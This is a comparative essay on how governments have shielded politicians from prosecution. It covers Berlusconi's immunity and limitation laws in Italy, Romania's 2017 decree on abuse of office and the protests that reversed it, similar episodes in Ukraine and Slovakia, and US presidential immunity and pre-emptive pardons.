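Berlusconi's coalition next tried to use the ordinary rule on postponements. Italian judges must postpone a hearing if they find that the defendant has a good reason for missing it, known as a "legitimate impediment". A law of April 2010 made a wide range of government activities count as legitimate impediments for the prime minister and ministers. It also let the Prime Minister's Office certify that an impediment was continuous, which obliged the court to postpone the trial for up to six months. The law was to last at most 18 months, while Parliament worked on a constitutional amendment.

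His lawyers used it at once. For a hearing on 12 April 2010 they cited an official trip to Washington, a valid reason to miss that day. They also produced a certificate from the general secretary of the Prime Minister's Office listing government business until 21 July. Berlusconi headed that office, but the state's lawyers argued that it was better for the office to certify the impediment than for him to do it himself.

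The Italian Constitutional Court's *Judgment No. 23 of 2011* (2011) removed the certificate and returned the decision on postponement to the trial judge. The prime minister could still ask for a postponement, but the judge had to assess "case by case" whether a specific commitment really prevented him from attending, much as for any other defendant.

In June 2011 Italians voted in a referendum to repeal the rest of the law. About 95 percent of voters supported repeal, and turnout was about 55 percent, just above the 50 percent required for a valid result. Voters were also deciding on nuclear power, three months after the Fukushima accident, and on the management of water services, so the turnout is weak evidence of how strongly they felt about Berlusconi's trials.

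### The laws that survived

False accounting, the crime of deliberately misstating a company's finances, had carried a maximum sentence of five years. In 2002 Berlusconi's government cut the maximum to 18 months for cases in which the false figures caused no loss to shareholders or creditors. When they did cause a loss at an unlisted company, prosecutors could now bring charges only if a victim complained. Misstatements that changed the pre-tax result by no more than 5 percent, or net assets by no more than 1 percent, were generally not punishable.

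Italian criminal law gives defendants the benefit of a later, milder law, so these changes also applied to trials already under way. In 2005 a Milan court acquitted Berlusconi of false accounting because the conduct he was charged with was no longer a crime.

The Constitutional Court could do little about this. It can annul an immunity and let a trial continue, but only Parliament can make conduct criminal. In 2004 the Court refused to annul the new thresholds because doing so would have widened the offense. The EU Court of Justice held in 2005 that prosecutors could not rely on EU company-law directives alone to impose the heavier liability. Parliament toughened the offense in 2015 but could not apply the new version to old accounts.

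The limitation law of December 2005 was broader still. Italians call it the *ex-Cirielli* because Edmondo Cirielli, the deputy who first proposed it, disowned it after his colleagues amended it. For most offenses the limitation period now equaled the maximum sentence, with a minimum of six years for serious crimes. Procedural steps such as an indictment could extend the period, but usually by no more than a quarter for first offenders, compared with a half under the old law. In 2006 the Constitutional Court applied the shorter periods to more of the trials already under way.

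Berlusconi and David Mills, a British tax lawyer, were on trial together when the *lodo Alfano* passed. Prosecutors alleged that Mills had received $600,000 for giving misleading evidence in two of Berlusconi's trials in the late 1990s. In a letter to his accountant, Mills described the money as a gift connected with his testimony, but he later retracted this. Both men denied the charge.

The maximum sentence for this kind of bribery was eight years:

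- Under the old law: a 10-year limitation period, extendable by half to 15 years.
- Under the 2005 law: an 8-year limitation period, extendable by a quarter to 10 years.

The *lodo Alfano* suspended Berlusconi's part of the trial in 2008, and the judges continued with Mills alone. They sentenced Mills to four and a half years in February 2009, and an appeal court upheld the sentence in October. But in February 2010 Italy's highest criminal court decided that the offense dated from November 1999, not February 2000 as prosecutors claimed, so the ten-year limitation period had expired three months earlier. The court cancelled the sentence but left in place an order that Mills pay €250,000 in damages to the Prime Minister's Office, which Berlusconi then headed. Under the old law, the limitation period would have run until November 2014.

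The 2009 judgment against the *lodo Alfano* reopened Berlusconi's trial in the Mills case and another over the purchase of television rights, as Blitz Quotidiano's *Lodo Alfano illegittimo decisione Corte a maggioranza* reported. The limitation period had stopped while the law suspended the proceedings, so it expired later for him than for Mills. His trial in the Mills case still ended without a verdict in February 2012, after prosecutors asked for five years in prison.

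The shorter limitation period ended this case, which the immunity had only delayed. It also helped people who held no office, because it covers everyone accused of the offense. The *lodo Alfano* did nothing for Mills and would do nothing for a protected politician's business associates. The constitutional lawyer Pugiotto describes the *lodo Alfano* as one more measure tailored to a single individual. Such tailoring is easier to see in a law about four officeholders than in a general limitation law.

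### The conviction of 2013

The other trial that the Court reopened in 2009 ended in a conviction for tax fraud. Berlusconi's television company had bought film rights through offshore companies that inflated the price, which reduced its taxable profit in Italy. On 1 August 2013 the highest criminal court upheld Berlusconi's four-year sentence. By then the case covered only the tax returns for 2002 and 2003, because the limitation period had expired for earlier years.

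He did not go to prison. In 2006 Parliament had passed a general pardon to relieve prison overcrowding, and it removed three years of his four-year sentence. He served the rest as community service, about four hours a week in a care home near Milan, and finished after roughly ten months. Prosecutors had finally raised the probability of punishment in Becker's formula to one, but the pardon and community service kept its severity low.

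Losing his seat probably hurt him more. A 2012 anti-corruption law, which his own party had supported, barred from Parliament anyone with a final sentence of more than two years. The Senate expelled him on 27 November 2013. A court lifted the ban early, in 2018. He won a seat in the European Parliament in 2019 and one in the Senate in 2022, the year before he died.

### Should an elected office carry immunity?

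Berlusconi maintained that left-wing magistrates were trying to remove a leader they could not beat at the polls. His acquittals give this some support. Higher courts acquitted him in the bribery case that ended in 2007, and also of paying for sex with a minor and of abusing his position to get her released from police custody. But several other cases ended because the limitation period expired or the law changed, which does not show whether the charges were justified, and courts at three levels found him guilty of tax fraud.

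Even if the Milan prosecutors were fair, Italy might want to protect its politicians from prosecutors who are not. Most democracies offer some protection of this kind. Hardt and Eliantonio compared 11 European states and found that all of them protect members of parliament for their votes, and nearly all fully protect them for what they say in parliament. Most also restrict their arrest. The German parliament must usually consent before prosecutors can charge one of its members, and Belgium requires parliamentary consent to try a minister. In Spain, only the Supreme Court can try ministers. Italian prosecutors needed Parliament's permission to proceed against its members until 1993, when Parliament gave up that protection during a huge corruption scandal.

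The *lodo Alfano* was still unusual. Hardt and Eliantonio found no other state in their sample that gave a prime minister more immunity than his ministers, or that had created such an immunity outside its constitutional documents. They also objected to the waiver, because an officeholder should not be able to give up an immunity that exists to protect the office. That objection is a little harsh on Alfano, since the Court had criticized the 2003 law for forcing officeholders to choose between their post and a trial.

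In many of these countries parliament can lift the immunity, whereas the *lodo Alfano* left the decision to the accused. That safeguard is weaker when the accused leads the parliamentary majority. In 2011 Berlusconi's deputies tried to give Parliament a similar say over his prosecution. The Chamber of Deputies argued that the police custody case concerned his conduct as prime minister, for which prosecutors need parliamentary consent. The Italian Constitutional Court (2012) held that ordinary courts need not ask Parliament whether an offense is ministerial. If they had been required to ask, his own coalition could have blocked the trial.

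France offers a better model for temporary immunity. A 2007 amendment confirmed that no court can try the president during his term, but it also suspends the limitation period so that prosecutors can proceed once he leaves. Jacques Chirac left the presidency in 2007, and in 2011 a Paris court convicted him of misusing city funds as mayor in the early 1990s and gave him a two-year suspended sentence. The US Supreme Court went further than France in 2024, when it gave presidents immunity that continues after they leave office for their official acts.

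## Romania: the 2017 decree on abuse of office and the protests that reversed it

A Romanian government can change the criminal code by decree in one evening, without first going through both houses of parliament as Berlusconi's coalition had to in Italy. Sorin Grindeanu's cabinet did so on 31 January 2017, less than a month after taking office. Under its decree, abuse of office that caused losses below 200,000 lei (about $48,000) would generally cease to be a crime. Five days later, during the largest demonstrations since the fall of communism in 1989, the cabinet repealed the decree before that change had taken effect.

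### How a cabinet can change the criminal code

The cabinet used an emergency ordinance, a decree with the force of law. The constitution allows one only in exceptional situations that cannot wait, and the government must explain the urgency in the text. The ordinance can take effect as soon as the government sends it to parliament and publishes it. The president can return an ordinary law to parliament but cannot return an ordinance. Parliament can reject an ordinance by passing a law, but the ordinance stays in force until then.

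The Constitutional Court can annul an ordinance, but few people can ask it to directly. The ombudsman, whom parliament elects, is one of them. Other people generally have to raise an objection to it in a court case to which the ordinance applies.

Romanian governments also use emergency decrees outside emergencies. In December 2012 the Venice Commission already considered their extensive use by successive majorities a risk to democracy.

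### What Ordinance 13 would have changed

The published agenda for the cabinet meeting of 31 January listed only the budget, according to Romania Insider's *Romanian Govt.’s ordinance decriminalizes major corruption offences*. The government had to ask the judicial council for an opinion but could ignore it. Cristi Danileț, a judge in Cluj and former member of the council, said on the news site CursDeGuvernare (2017) that the council received the final draft at 5 p.m. and called a meeting for 9 the next morning, but the government adopted the ordinance at 9:30 p.m., before that meeting.

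An official commits abuse of office by breaking the law in his work and causing harm. Besides setting a 200,000 lei threshold for the crime, the ordinance cut the maximum sentence from seven years to three. That would have shortened the limitation period from eight years to five, so some cases above the threshold would have ended too.

Other provisions would have helped business allies more directly. An official who favored a former boss, a business partner or someone who had paid for his holiday would not have committed the crime of conflict of interest. The ordinance also exempted people who helped offenders by issuing or approving legislation, which would have covered the ministers who adopted the ordinance.

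The best-known beneficiary was Liviu Dragnea, leader of the governing Social Democrats. An earlier conviction for electoral fraud kept him from becoming prime minister, but many Romanians thought he ran the government. He was on trial, accused of using his influence to get state salaries for two people who worked at his party's headquarters, and he denied the charge. The alleged loss was about 108,000 lei, well below the decree's threshold. Fortune's *Mass Protests Force Romania to Scrap Law Decriminalizing Graft* (2017), a Reuters report, adds that dozens of politicians from all parties stood to benefit.

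### Why one day in force would have been enough

The government also sent parliament a bill on pardons that night, but decriminalization would have protected Dragnea better. In Romania a pardon cancels all or part of a sentence, so a court can still try the case and record a conviction. If an act is decriminalized, prosecutors and judges have to close pending cases, people already in prison for it go free, and the conviction disappears from their record. Victims can still sue for damages, but Danileț points out that they must pay court fees and experts themselves.

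A later government could not have undone this either. Like Italy, Romania gives a defendant the benefit of a milder law passed after the offense. The Romanian rule also covers an emergency ordinance that parliament later rejects or the Constitutional Court annuls, as long as it was in force for a time. Danileț gives an extreme example in CursDeGuvernare's *Government becomes more powerful than Parliament* (2017). If a government decriminalized murder and parliament restored the offense the next day, prosecutors would still have to close the files on earlier murders.

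The changes to the criminal code were due to take effect on 11 February, ten days after publication, which gave opponents a fixed deadline. When a chief prosecutor spares an ally, a successor can reopen the file, as Hungary's prosecutors did in the Elios case. After 11 February, there would have been no offense left to prosecute.

### The government's defense

Justice minister Florin Iordache said the ordinance brought the criminal code into line with Constitutional Court rulings that the government or parliament should already have carried out, Antena 3 reported. In 2016 the Court had indeed found the definition of abuse of office too vague and limited the offence to breaches of the law. Danileț, though a critic, agreed that several other provisions, including one on drunk driving, correctly followed the Court's rulings.

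But the 2016 ruling did not require a threshold of 200,000 lei, and Danileț called the figure arbitrary. Later in 2017, the Court said parliament should set a minimum level of harm for the offense, so having a threshold was defensible. A government that only wanted to carry out the ruling could have proposed a lower threshold in an ordinary bill.

The government's claim of urgency was weaker. Some of the rulings were more than a year old, and the decree was not due to take effect for ten days, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency. The government also cited an EU directive, but the ombudsman found that the directive's deadline was April 2018, according to Stiri pe surse's *Ombudsman notifies CCR on OUG regarding amendments to Criminal Codes*. The government's other argument, prison overcrowding, was a better reason for the pardon bill than for the decree.

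### From adoption to repeal

Romanians had been protesting since mid-January, when the government's plans became known. President Klaus Iohannis, an opponent of the Social Democrats, joined one march. Thousands of people gathered outside the government building within hours of the ordinance's adoption.

On 1 February the judicial council voted to take the dispute to the Constitutional Court. The ombudsman at first said he could not challenge provisions that were not yet in force, according to Romania Insider's *Romania’s Superior Council of Magistracy to notify Constitutional Court* (2017). Danileț argued that they could be challenged once published. If the ombudsman had waited until 11 February, when the provisions were due to take effect, even a successful challenge would have come too late to save the pending cases.

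The crowds kept growing, and on Friday 3 February up to 250,000 people demonstrated across the country, according to DW's *Socialists repeal corruption decree in Romania* (2017). On Saturday the police estimated 330,000 nationwide, including 170,000 outside Grindeanu's office. That evening Grindeanu announced that he would withdraw the ordinance, saying he did not want to divide the country.

The cabinet repealed the decree on Sunday 5 February by a second emergency ordinance. The largest protest took place that same day, partly because Grindeanu had talked of taking similar changes through parliament. Media estimates of its size vary. DW gives about half a million people nationwide and 200,000 to 300,000 in Bucharest, while RFE/RL's *Romanians brave the cold to keep up pressure on government* (2017) gives 600,000 nationwide. The police figures for Saturday are probably more reliable.

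The Constitutional Court contributed little to the reversal. On 8 February it held that the government had been entitled to issue the ordinance and did not need the judicial council's approval for every bill on justice, as Romania Insider's *Court* (2017) reported. The next day it dismissed the ombudsman's challenge. Parliament could still have revived the decree by approving it and rejecting the repeal, as Popescu noted in *Romania’s Constitutional Court dismisses Ombudsman’s notification on justice ordinance* (2017). Iordache resigned on 9 February, and parliament formally rejected the decree later that month.

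Anti-corruption prosecutors had meanwhile begun investigating how the ordinance came about and whether Grindeanu and Iordache had meant to help party colleagues, friends or political sponsors escape punishment. On 27 February the Constitutional Court ruled, by a majority, that prosecutors had no power to investigate this. According to a summary in a Venice Commission bulletin (2017), the Court reasoned that a law applies to an indefinite number of people, so a friend who benefits from it has not received an undue advantage under criminal law.

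This reasoning would excuse any law written to benefit particular people. But if prosecutors can investigate ministers for making a law milder, they can intimidate any government that wants to reform the criminal code. Under the ruling, ministers who write a law to shield their friends risk only political consequences, although the ruling need not protect a minister who took a bribe to do so.

### What the protesters could not stop

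The Social Democrats stayed in power, and their government tried to remove Laura Codruța Kövesi, who led the National Anticorruption Directorate. Its prosecutors had brought the case against Dragnea. In February 2018 the new justice minister, Tudorel Toader, proposed dismissing Kövesi, accusing her of exceeding her powers. Iohannis refused, and the prime minister asked the Constitutional Court to treat the refusal as a conflict between state institutions (Constitutional Court of Romania, 2018). The Court ordered Iohannis to sign the dismissal, and he did so in July.

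In 2020 the European Court of Human Rights found that Romania had violated Kövesi's freedom of expression and her right to go to court. The court had earlier made the same findings against Hungary in András Baka's case. Kövesi did not get her post back, but by the time of the ruling she was the European Union's first chief prosecutor.

Parliament also rewrote the three main laws on judges and prosecutors. The changes created a special section to investigate magistrates, including the prosecutors who handled corruption cases. The government then amended the new laws by emergency ordinance three times in 2018 and twice in early 2019, according to the Venice Commission (2019). Radio Romania International (2019) reported that the commission told Romania to drastically limit such ordinances because they weakened outside checks on the government.

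Some of the program failed. According to the Council of Europe, the Constitutional Court found in October 2018 that more than 60 articles of a draft law on criminal procedure were unconstitutional. Parliament abolished the special section in 2022.

Dragnea's trial continued throughout, and in June 2018 the High Court sentenced him to three and a half years in prison for inciting abuse of office. If Ordinance 13 had taken effect, the court would probably have had to acquit him. On 26 May 2019 the Social Democrats did badly in the European elections, and most voters in an advisory referendum supported banning both pardons for corruption and emergency ordinances on criminal law. The next day the court upheld Dragnea's sentence and he went to prison, while his party was still in government. He served a little over two years.

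### Ukraine and Slovakia

Ukraine's parliament tried to weaken anti-corruption investigators without changing any criminal offense. On 22 July 2025 it passed a law putting two independent bodies, the National Anti-Corruption Bureau (NABU) and the Specialized Anti-Corruption Prosecutor's Office (SAPO), under the prosecutor general. President Volodymyr Zelensky signed it that evening. Protests began at once, although the country was at war. According to Censor.NET's *NABU and the SAPO on anniversary of “cardboard protests”* (2026), the law took effect on 23 July, a bill to reverse it reached parliament on the 24th, and parliament passed that bill on the 31st.

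In November 2025 Ukraine's National Anti-Corruption Bureau (NABU) accused Timur Mindich, a former business partner of Zelensky, of organizing kickbacks at the state nuclear company. Mindich had already left the country. A prosecutor general with control over NABU and the Specialized Anti-Corruption Prosecutor's Office might have stopped the case.

But pressure on investigators continued in other forms. *Beyond the protests* (More, 2026) counts 29 cases of pressure on anti-corruption activists since mid-2025, including 24 that involved searches that More considers arbitrary. ZMINA, the human rights group where More works, compiled the count and classified the cases itself. NABU and SAPO say some whistleblowers have stopped cooperating because they fear for their safety.

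In Slovakia the protesters lost. Robert Fico returned as prime minister in October 2023 and soon proposed closing the Special Prosecutor's Office, which had pursued officials and businessmen linked to his earlier governments. His coalition also wanted lighter penalties for corruption and other economic crimes, and shorter limitation periods. Fico said the office was politically biased and the existing penalties were too harsh.

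Tens of thousands of people demonstrated over the following weeks, but parliament passed the package in February 2024. President Zuzana Čaputová challenged it in the Constitutional Court, which suspended the changes to the criminal code but let the office close in March. In July the Court upheld most of the changes, and they took effect in August.

| | Romania, 2017 | Ukraine, 2025 | Slovakia, 2024 |
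|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Narrower offenses | Loss of independence for two anti-corruption bodies | Special prosecutor's office closed; lighter penalties and shorter limitation periods |
| Adopted by | Cabinet | Parliament | Parliament |
| Reversed | After 5 days | After 9 days | No |
| In force before reversal | No, for the narrower offenses | Yes | Not reversed |

### Why some reversals worked

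Timing was decisive in Romania because a milder criminal law cannot be taken back from people who have already benefited from it. It mattered less in Ukraine, where the law changed who controlled investigations, so parliament could restore the old arrangement after a week with little permanent damage. But more time does not guarantee success. Slovak protesters had about six months before the new criminal code took effect and still did not succeed.

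Foreign governments and the EU had some influence in all three countries. The EU was monitoring Romania's justice system, and nine Western countries, including Germany and the United States, warned that the decree could harm Romania's partnerships in the EU and NATO. Ukraine wanted to join the EU and depended on foreign money to fight the war. Slovakia needed EU funds, and in July 2024 its parliament made a concession by toughening the rules on fraud against the EU budget, but it did not bring back the special prosecutor's office.

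Divisions within the government explain less. One Romanian minister resigned in protest, but the coalition held together and survived a no-confidence vote on 8 February. In Ukraine, the same parliament that passed the law reversed it. Fico's coalition had a narrow majority but stayed united.

The size of the crowds doesn't explain the difference either, because Ukraine's were far smaller than Romania's. It may have mattered more that Grindeanu could repeal his decree at a single cabinet meeting. Fico had told voters before the election that he wanted to remove the special prosecutor, so backing down would have lost him more support among his voters.

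Three cases are too few to separate this many possible causes. They are also well known, and a comparison like this may miss governments that dropped a plan early because they feared protests. Romania offers a slightly better test, since the same party was in power when tens of thousands protested in Bucharest on 10 August 2018. Hundreds of people were hurt when the gendarmerie cleared the square, and the government kept its justice laws. By then its changes were spread over several statutes and many months, so there was no single decree to withdraw.

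A South Korean law of 2026 shows that it can be hard to tell a legal reform from an attempt to protect politicians from prosecution. On 31 July, after the ruling party's majority had cut off a filibuster, the National Assembly voted 175 to 2 to end prosecutors' power to investigate. Prokerala's *South Korea's National Assembly passes bill on stripping prosecution of investigative powers* (2026) reports that the bill also makes it easier for courts to dismiss indictments. The opposition called this "tailor-made legislation" for President Lee Jae Myung, who has criminal cases against him. But separating investigation from prosecution is a respectable aim, and a judge would still have to decide on any dismissal, so the law protects politicians less clearly than Ordinance 13 did.

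Shorter limitation periods can end cases too, as they did for Berlusconi. According to Albeu's *Zajkova*, North Macedonia's opposition Liberal Democrats say that changes made in September 2023 let some abuse-of-office cases end without a judgment. In December 2025 thousands of Romanians protested again, partly because the limitation periods in major corruption cases had expired. A government can lengthen the period for future cases, but it can't revive cases that have already expired.

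## The United States: presidential immunity and pardons before conviction

The Romanian cabinet tried to rewrite the criminal code to protect Liviu Dragnea and his colleagues. An American president can protect a friend from federal charges by signing a pardon, because the constitution lets him pardon an offense before trial. Since July 2024 he has also had wide immunity for his own conduct in office. That immunity doesn't cover other people, so an executive who broke the law for him would have to rely mostly on a pardon.

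### Three classes of presidential act

In August 2023 a federal grand jury charged Donald Trump with four offenses over his attempt to stay in office after losing the 2020 election. Prosecutors alleged that he and others spread false claims of fraud, organized false slates of presidential electors in seven states, and pressed the Justice Department and the vice president to help. Trump argued that former presidents were immune from prosecution for official acts. In *Trump v. United States* (2024), the Supreme Court accepted much of this argument by six votes to three.

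The American constitution has no clause giving presidents immunity from prosecution. Chief Justice John Roberts derived that immunity from the separation of powers. The Italian Constitutional Court had faced a similar gap in 2009 and told Silvio Berlusconi's coalition that filling it would require a constitutional amendment.

The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Immunity from Criminal Prosecution in Trump v. United States* (2024) summarizes the ruling as three tiers: absolute immunity for core powers, at least presumptive immunity for other official acts, and none for unofficial acts.

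Core powers are those that the Constitution gives to the president alone. Roberts's examples include pardoning offenders, dismissing senior officials and recognizing foreign governments. He reasoned that Congress may not restrict these powers, so it cannot make their use a crime, and courts may not examine how a president used them. He also counted discussions with the Justice Department about whom to investigate as a use of core powers. Trump had allegedly asked the department to open sham investigations and threatened to replace the acting attorney general for resisting. The majority held that Trump was absolutely immune from prosecution for this, whatever his purpose. A president who tells prosecutors to leave a friend alone is therefore probably immune too.

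The middle tier extends to the "outer perimeter" of the president's duties. Prosecutors can overcome the presumption of immunity only by showing that a criminal charge would pose no danger of intruding on the authority and functions of the executive branch. The Court did not decide whether the immunity is presumptive or absolute, so even this exception may not exist.

Trump's pressure on Vice President Mike Pence to reject electoral votes shows how hard the test is to meet. The president has no role in counting those votes, so prosecutors could argue that charging him would not intrude on presidential functions. But Roberts added that presidents also rely on the vice president's tie-breaking vote in the Senate, and that prosecution might inhibit their conversations about that vote. He left the question to the trial judge. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, found it hard to imagine any prosecution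 that the majority would consider free of the danger of intrusion.

A president has no immunity for unofficial acts, but the category is narrow. A judge must treat an act as official unless it is "manifestly or palpably" beyond the president's authority. The judge may not consider the president's motives, or call an act unofficial merely because it allegedly broke the law. Judges decide whether a speech or post is official by looking at its content, form and context, because a president sometimes speaks as a candidate or party leader.

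### Evidence of official acts

The majority also barred prosecutors from using immune acts as evidence of other crimes. Trump's prosecutors had wanted to use some of his official acts to show that he knew his claims of fraud were false. Roberts said this would let a jury indirectly punish a president for immune conduct.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who joined most of the opinion, rejected this part. She wrote that the jury in a bribery trial has to hear both what the president received and what he did in return. Roberts answered in a footnote that prosecutors may use the public record to prove that the president performed the act, and may show what he demanded or accepted for it. They may not use testimony or private records from him or his advisers that probe the act itself. A jury could learn that a president took money and then awarded a contract, but it probably could not hear an adviser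 testify about the reasons the president gave for awarding it.

Barrett would also have settled more of the case at once. She saw no plausible argument for immunity over the false elector slates, since the president has no authority over how states appoint electors. The three dissenters agreed, leaving this view one vote short of a majority.

Roberts's main practical argument was that, without immunity, each administration might prosecute the last one. He wrote that federal conspiracy law is broad enough for an ambitious prosecutor to charge a former president with enforcing the drug or immigration laws too weakly. Sotomayor replied that grand juries, unanimous trial juries and the high standard of proof would stop baseless cases. She added that every earlier president had assumed he could face charges after leaving office, and had governed anyway. She also cited research by the law professor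 Saikrishna Prakash and other scholars showing that some early state constitutions explicitly gave governors immunity, and argued that the framers knew of such clauses and did not copy them.

Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard professor who once led the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, thinks the immunity itself matters less than its critics fear. He worries more about the opinion's discussion of exclusive presidential power.

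Roberts's fear is reasonable, as the Polish dispute shows. One of the safeguards Sotomayor relied on, the Justice Department's impartiality, can disappear quickly. But the immunity applies equally to a president who sold his office and one with a vindictive successor. It is also most useful to a president who has captured the prosecution service, because his orders to prosecutors have absolute immunity.

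### The ruling in the lower courts

No judge sorted the charges against Trump into the three classes. The special counsel, Jack Smith, obtained a new indictment in August 2024 that left out the Justice Department allegations. He dropped the case after Trump won the election that November, because the department does not prosecute sitting presidents. The ruling had let Trump appeal on immunity before any trial, so even a weak claim could have delayed the trial by several more months.

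Trump's state conviction in New York is still unresolved. In May 2024 a jury found him guilty on 34 counts of falsifying business records to conceal a $130,000 payment to the adult film performer Stormy Daniels, who said they had had an affair. The judge gave him no punishment. Trump denies the affair and any wrongdoing, and his lawyers say prosecutors relied on evidence that the Supreme Court later barred, including testimony about conversations in the Oval Office.

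Trump has asked three times to move the case to federal court. Judge Alvin Hellerstein refused each time, most recently in August 2026, when he wrote that presidential immunity does not cover paying hush money. On 23 November an appeals court found that he had erred and ordered a prompt new decision, according to WFTV's *Federal appeals court gives President Donald Trump a path*, an Associated Press report. Hellerstein had died in October, so another judge must now decide, two and a half years after the verdict, whether the case belongs in federal court. The appeals court also asked for a halt to Trump's appeal in the state courts. IBTimes UK's *Trump Gets Fresh Chance To Overturn Stormy Daniels Hush Money Conviction* (2026) points out that the panel has not decided whether the trial evidence violated the 2024 ruling.

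Presidents have had immunity from private lawsuits over official acts since 1982, and judges have also had trouble deciding which acts count as official in those cases. Judge Amit Mehta, who is hearing a lawsuit by members of Congress over the attack on the Capitol, rejected important parts of Trump's immunity defense but held that one tweet, sent while rioters were storming the building, was immune. In July 2026 he declined to reconsider and opened the way for an appeal, according to Raw Story's *Trump immunity in question after judge finds tweet 'poured gasoline'* (2026). Trump has also cited the 2024 ruling in asking the Supreme Court to overturn a jury's $83.3 million defamation award to the writer E. Jean Carroll, according to Law360's *Trump Asks Supreme Court To Upend $83M Carroll Verdict*.

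### Does the immunity reach the president's helpers?

The U.S. Supreme Court gave immunity to presidents and did not mention extending it to aides or private partners. Chief Justice Roberts's reasoning mostly counts against extending it, because he stressed that the president is the only person who is a branch of government. But he also quoted an older case under which immunity depends on "the nature of the function performed", not on who performs it, so an aide could argue that he was performing the president's function.

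His best precedent would be *Gravel v. United States* (1972). Senator Mike Gravel had read the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into a subcommittee's record, and a grand jury wanted to question his aide. The Supreme Court held that a legislator's immunity covers an aide for acts that would be protected if the legislator did them personally. The immunity did not cover arranging for a private company to publish the papers.

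President Richard Nixon's aides later made the same argument in *Harlow v. Fitzgerald* (1982). The Court refused to give them the president's absolute immunity from lawsuits, though it left open an exception for some work on national security and foreign policy. Three years later, in *Mitchell v. Forsyth*, it refused absolute immunity to a former attorney general who had authorized a wiretap in the name of national security. A company executive is further from the president's functions than an attorney general is. Both cases were civil, and the Court has usually been less willing to excuse officials from criminal charges than from civil suits.

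A helper might argue instead that there was no crime to help with. If Congress cannot criminalize a president's use of a core power, a lawyer who drafts a corrupt pardon at the president's request has a decent argument that he assisted a lawful act. The argument doesn't work for someone whose own conduct is a crime in itself. A businessman who offers money for a pardon commits bribery by offering it, and a hacker commits a crime by breaking into a computer, no matter who asked him to. The argument is also weaker outside the core powers, because American juries can convict a helper even after another jury has acquitted the main offender.

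The rule against using a president's official acts as evidence could be more useful to a defendant who acted at the president's request. Prosecutors might need to show what the president asked him to do, and he could object that the request was an official act. But Roberts excluded such evidence to keep presidents from worrying about their own prosecution, and that worry mostly disappears when someone else is on trial. The Watergate cases support the prosecutors. In 1974 the Supreme Court ordered Nixon to hand over tapes of his White House conversations for the trial of his associates. Jurors heard the tapes, and Nixon's former attorney general and two of his closest aides went to prison. Roberts relied on the 1974 decision and did not overrule it. Even so, a friendly president could claim executive privilege over newer records, and resolving that claim in court would take time.

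Reliance on official assurances is the helper's most realistic defense. Sotomayor and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson discuss the related defense of public authority, which excuses a police officer who speeds after a suspect. Courts have sometimes extended similar protection to private people. In 1971 two men broke into the office of a psychiatrist who had treated Daniel Ellsberg, the source of the Pentagon Papers. They were working for E. Howard Hunt, who had an office in the White House. In *United States v. Barker* (1976), a federal appeals court overturned their convictions because the jury should have considered whether they reasonably believed Hunt had authority to order the break-in.

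A defendant's belief in the president's authority has to be reasonable. In 2021 Judge Beryl Howell rejected the argument that Trump's words could excuse a man charged over the attack on the Capitol, because no president can authorize an attack on Congress.

A written opinion that the conduct is lawful is safer. Goldsmith wrote in *The Terror Presidency* (2007) that the Office of Legal Counsel can in effect give officials an advance pardon for acts at the edge of vague criminal laws. Telephone companies that helped the government intercept communications without warrants after September 2001 received written assurances that the president had authorized the program and that it was lawful. Customers sued them anyway, and the companies remained at risk until Congress passed a law in 2008 that let judges dismiss the lawsuits.

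In 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi wrote to Apple, Google and other companies that they had broken no law by supporting TikTok, although Congress had banned them from doing so. She also gave up the government's claims against them. A later administration could dispute her power to give up those claims, but it would still find it awkward to punish companies that had relied on her letters.

A group of retired admirals and generals warned the Supreme Court that immunity would protect a president who gave unlawful orders but leave the people who carried them out liable. A company executive who carried out such an order without a legal opinion or a pardon would be in much the same position.

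### How a pardon can come before a charge

The constitution lets the president pardon "Offences against the United States", except in cases of impeachment. It does not require a conviction or even an accusation.

The Supreme Court confirmed this in *Ex parte Garland* (1867). Augustus Garland, an Arkansas lawyer, had served in the Confederate congress. President Andrew Johnson pardoned him in 1865, before any trial, but a new law barred lawyers from the federal courts unless they swore that they had never supported the rebellion. The Court ruled five to four that Garland could practice. The majority wrote that a president can pardon any federal offense "at any time after its commission", including before legal proceedings begin. Five years later, in a case that Roberts cites, the Court held that Congress cannot change a pardon's effect.

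In *Burdick v. United States* (1915) the Court held that a person can refuse a pardon. George Burdick, an editor at the *New York Tribune*, refused to tell a grand jury where his newspaper had learned about alleged customs fraud, saying that his answers might incriminate him. President Woodrow Wilson pardoned him to remove that excuse. Burdick turned the pardon down, and the Court ruled that he could therefore stay silent.

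The justices also remarked that a pardon carries an imputation of guilt and that accepting one amounts to a confession. The Court did not need this remark to decide the case, though people often repeat it as settled law. In 2021 a federal appeals court held that a soldier did not confess guilt by accepting a pardon from Trump. *Burdick* has a more practical consequence, which is that a pardon can force its recipient to testify. Someone who no longer risks prosecution can't refuse on the ground that he might incriminate himself. He can still refuse if he has reason to fear state charges.

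President Gerald Ford gave the best-known pre-emptive pardon on 8 September 1974, a month after Nixon resigned over Watergate. It covered every federal offense that Nixon had committed or might have committed during his presidency. Ford said that a trial could be more than a year away, that the delay would divide the country, and that Nixon and his family had suffered enough. Sotomayor argued that the pardon made sense only if both men believed that a former president could face prosecution for official acts. Roberts answered that no court had ever considered the question, so the country's practice did not settle it.

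In December 1992 President George H. W. Bush pardoned Caspar Weinberger, a former defense secretary, less than two weeks before Weinberger was due to stand trial on charges of lying about secret arms sales to Iran. Bush called Weinberger a patriot and objected to treating policy differences as crimes. The prosecutor, Lawrence Walsh, said the pardon completed a cover-up. Bush had been vice president at the time of the sales and might have had to testify at the trial.

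### Biden's pardons and Trump's

On his last day in office, 20 January 2025, President Joe Biden pardoned several people whom Trump had threatened or criticized. They included General Mark Milley, the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and Anthony Fauci, who had helped lead the response to Covid-19. Biden also pardoned the members and staff of the congressional committee that had investigated the attack on the Capitol, and the police officers who had testified before the committee. He said he feared baseless and politically motivated investigations, which can ruin the finances and reputations even of people who have done nothing wrong. He added that accepting a pardon was not an admission of guilt.

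Minutes before his term ended, Biden pardoned three siblings and two of their spouses for similar reasons. The month before, he had pardoned his son Hunter for any federal offense over almost eleven years, although Hunter had been charged with only a few. Protecting Fauci from a vindictive prosecutor is easier to justify than protecting the president's own family, but Biden used the same kind of pardon for both. A president who expects his successor to abuse the prosecution service will find it hard not to pardon his relatives.

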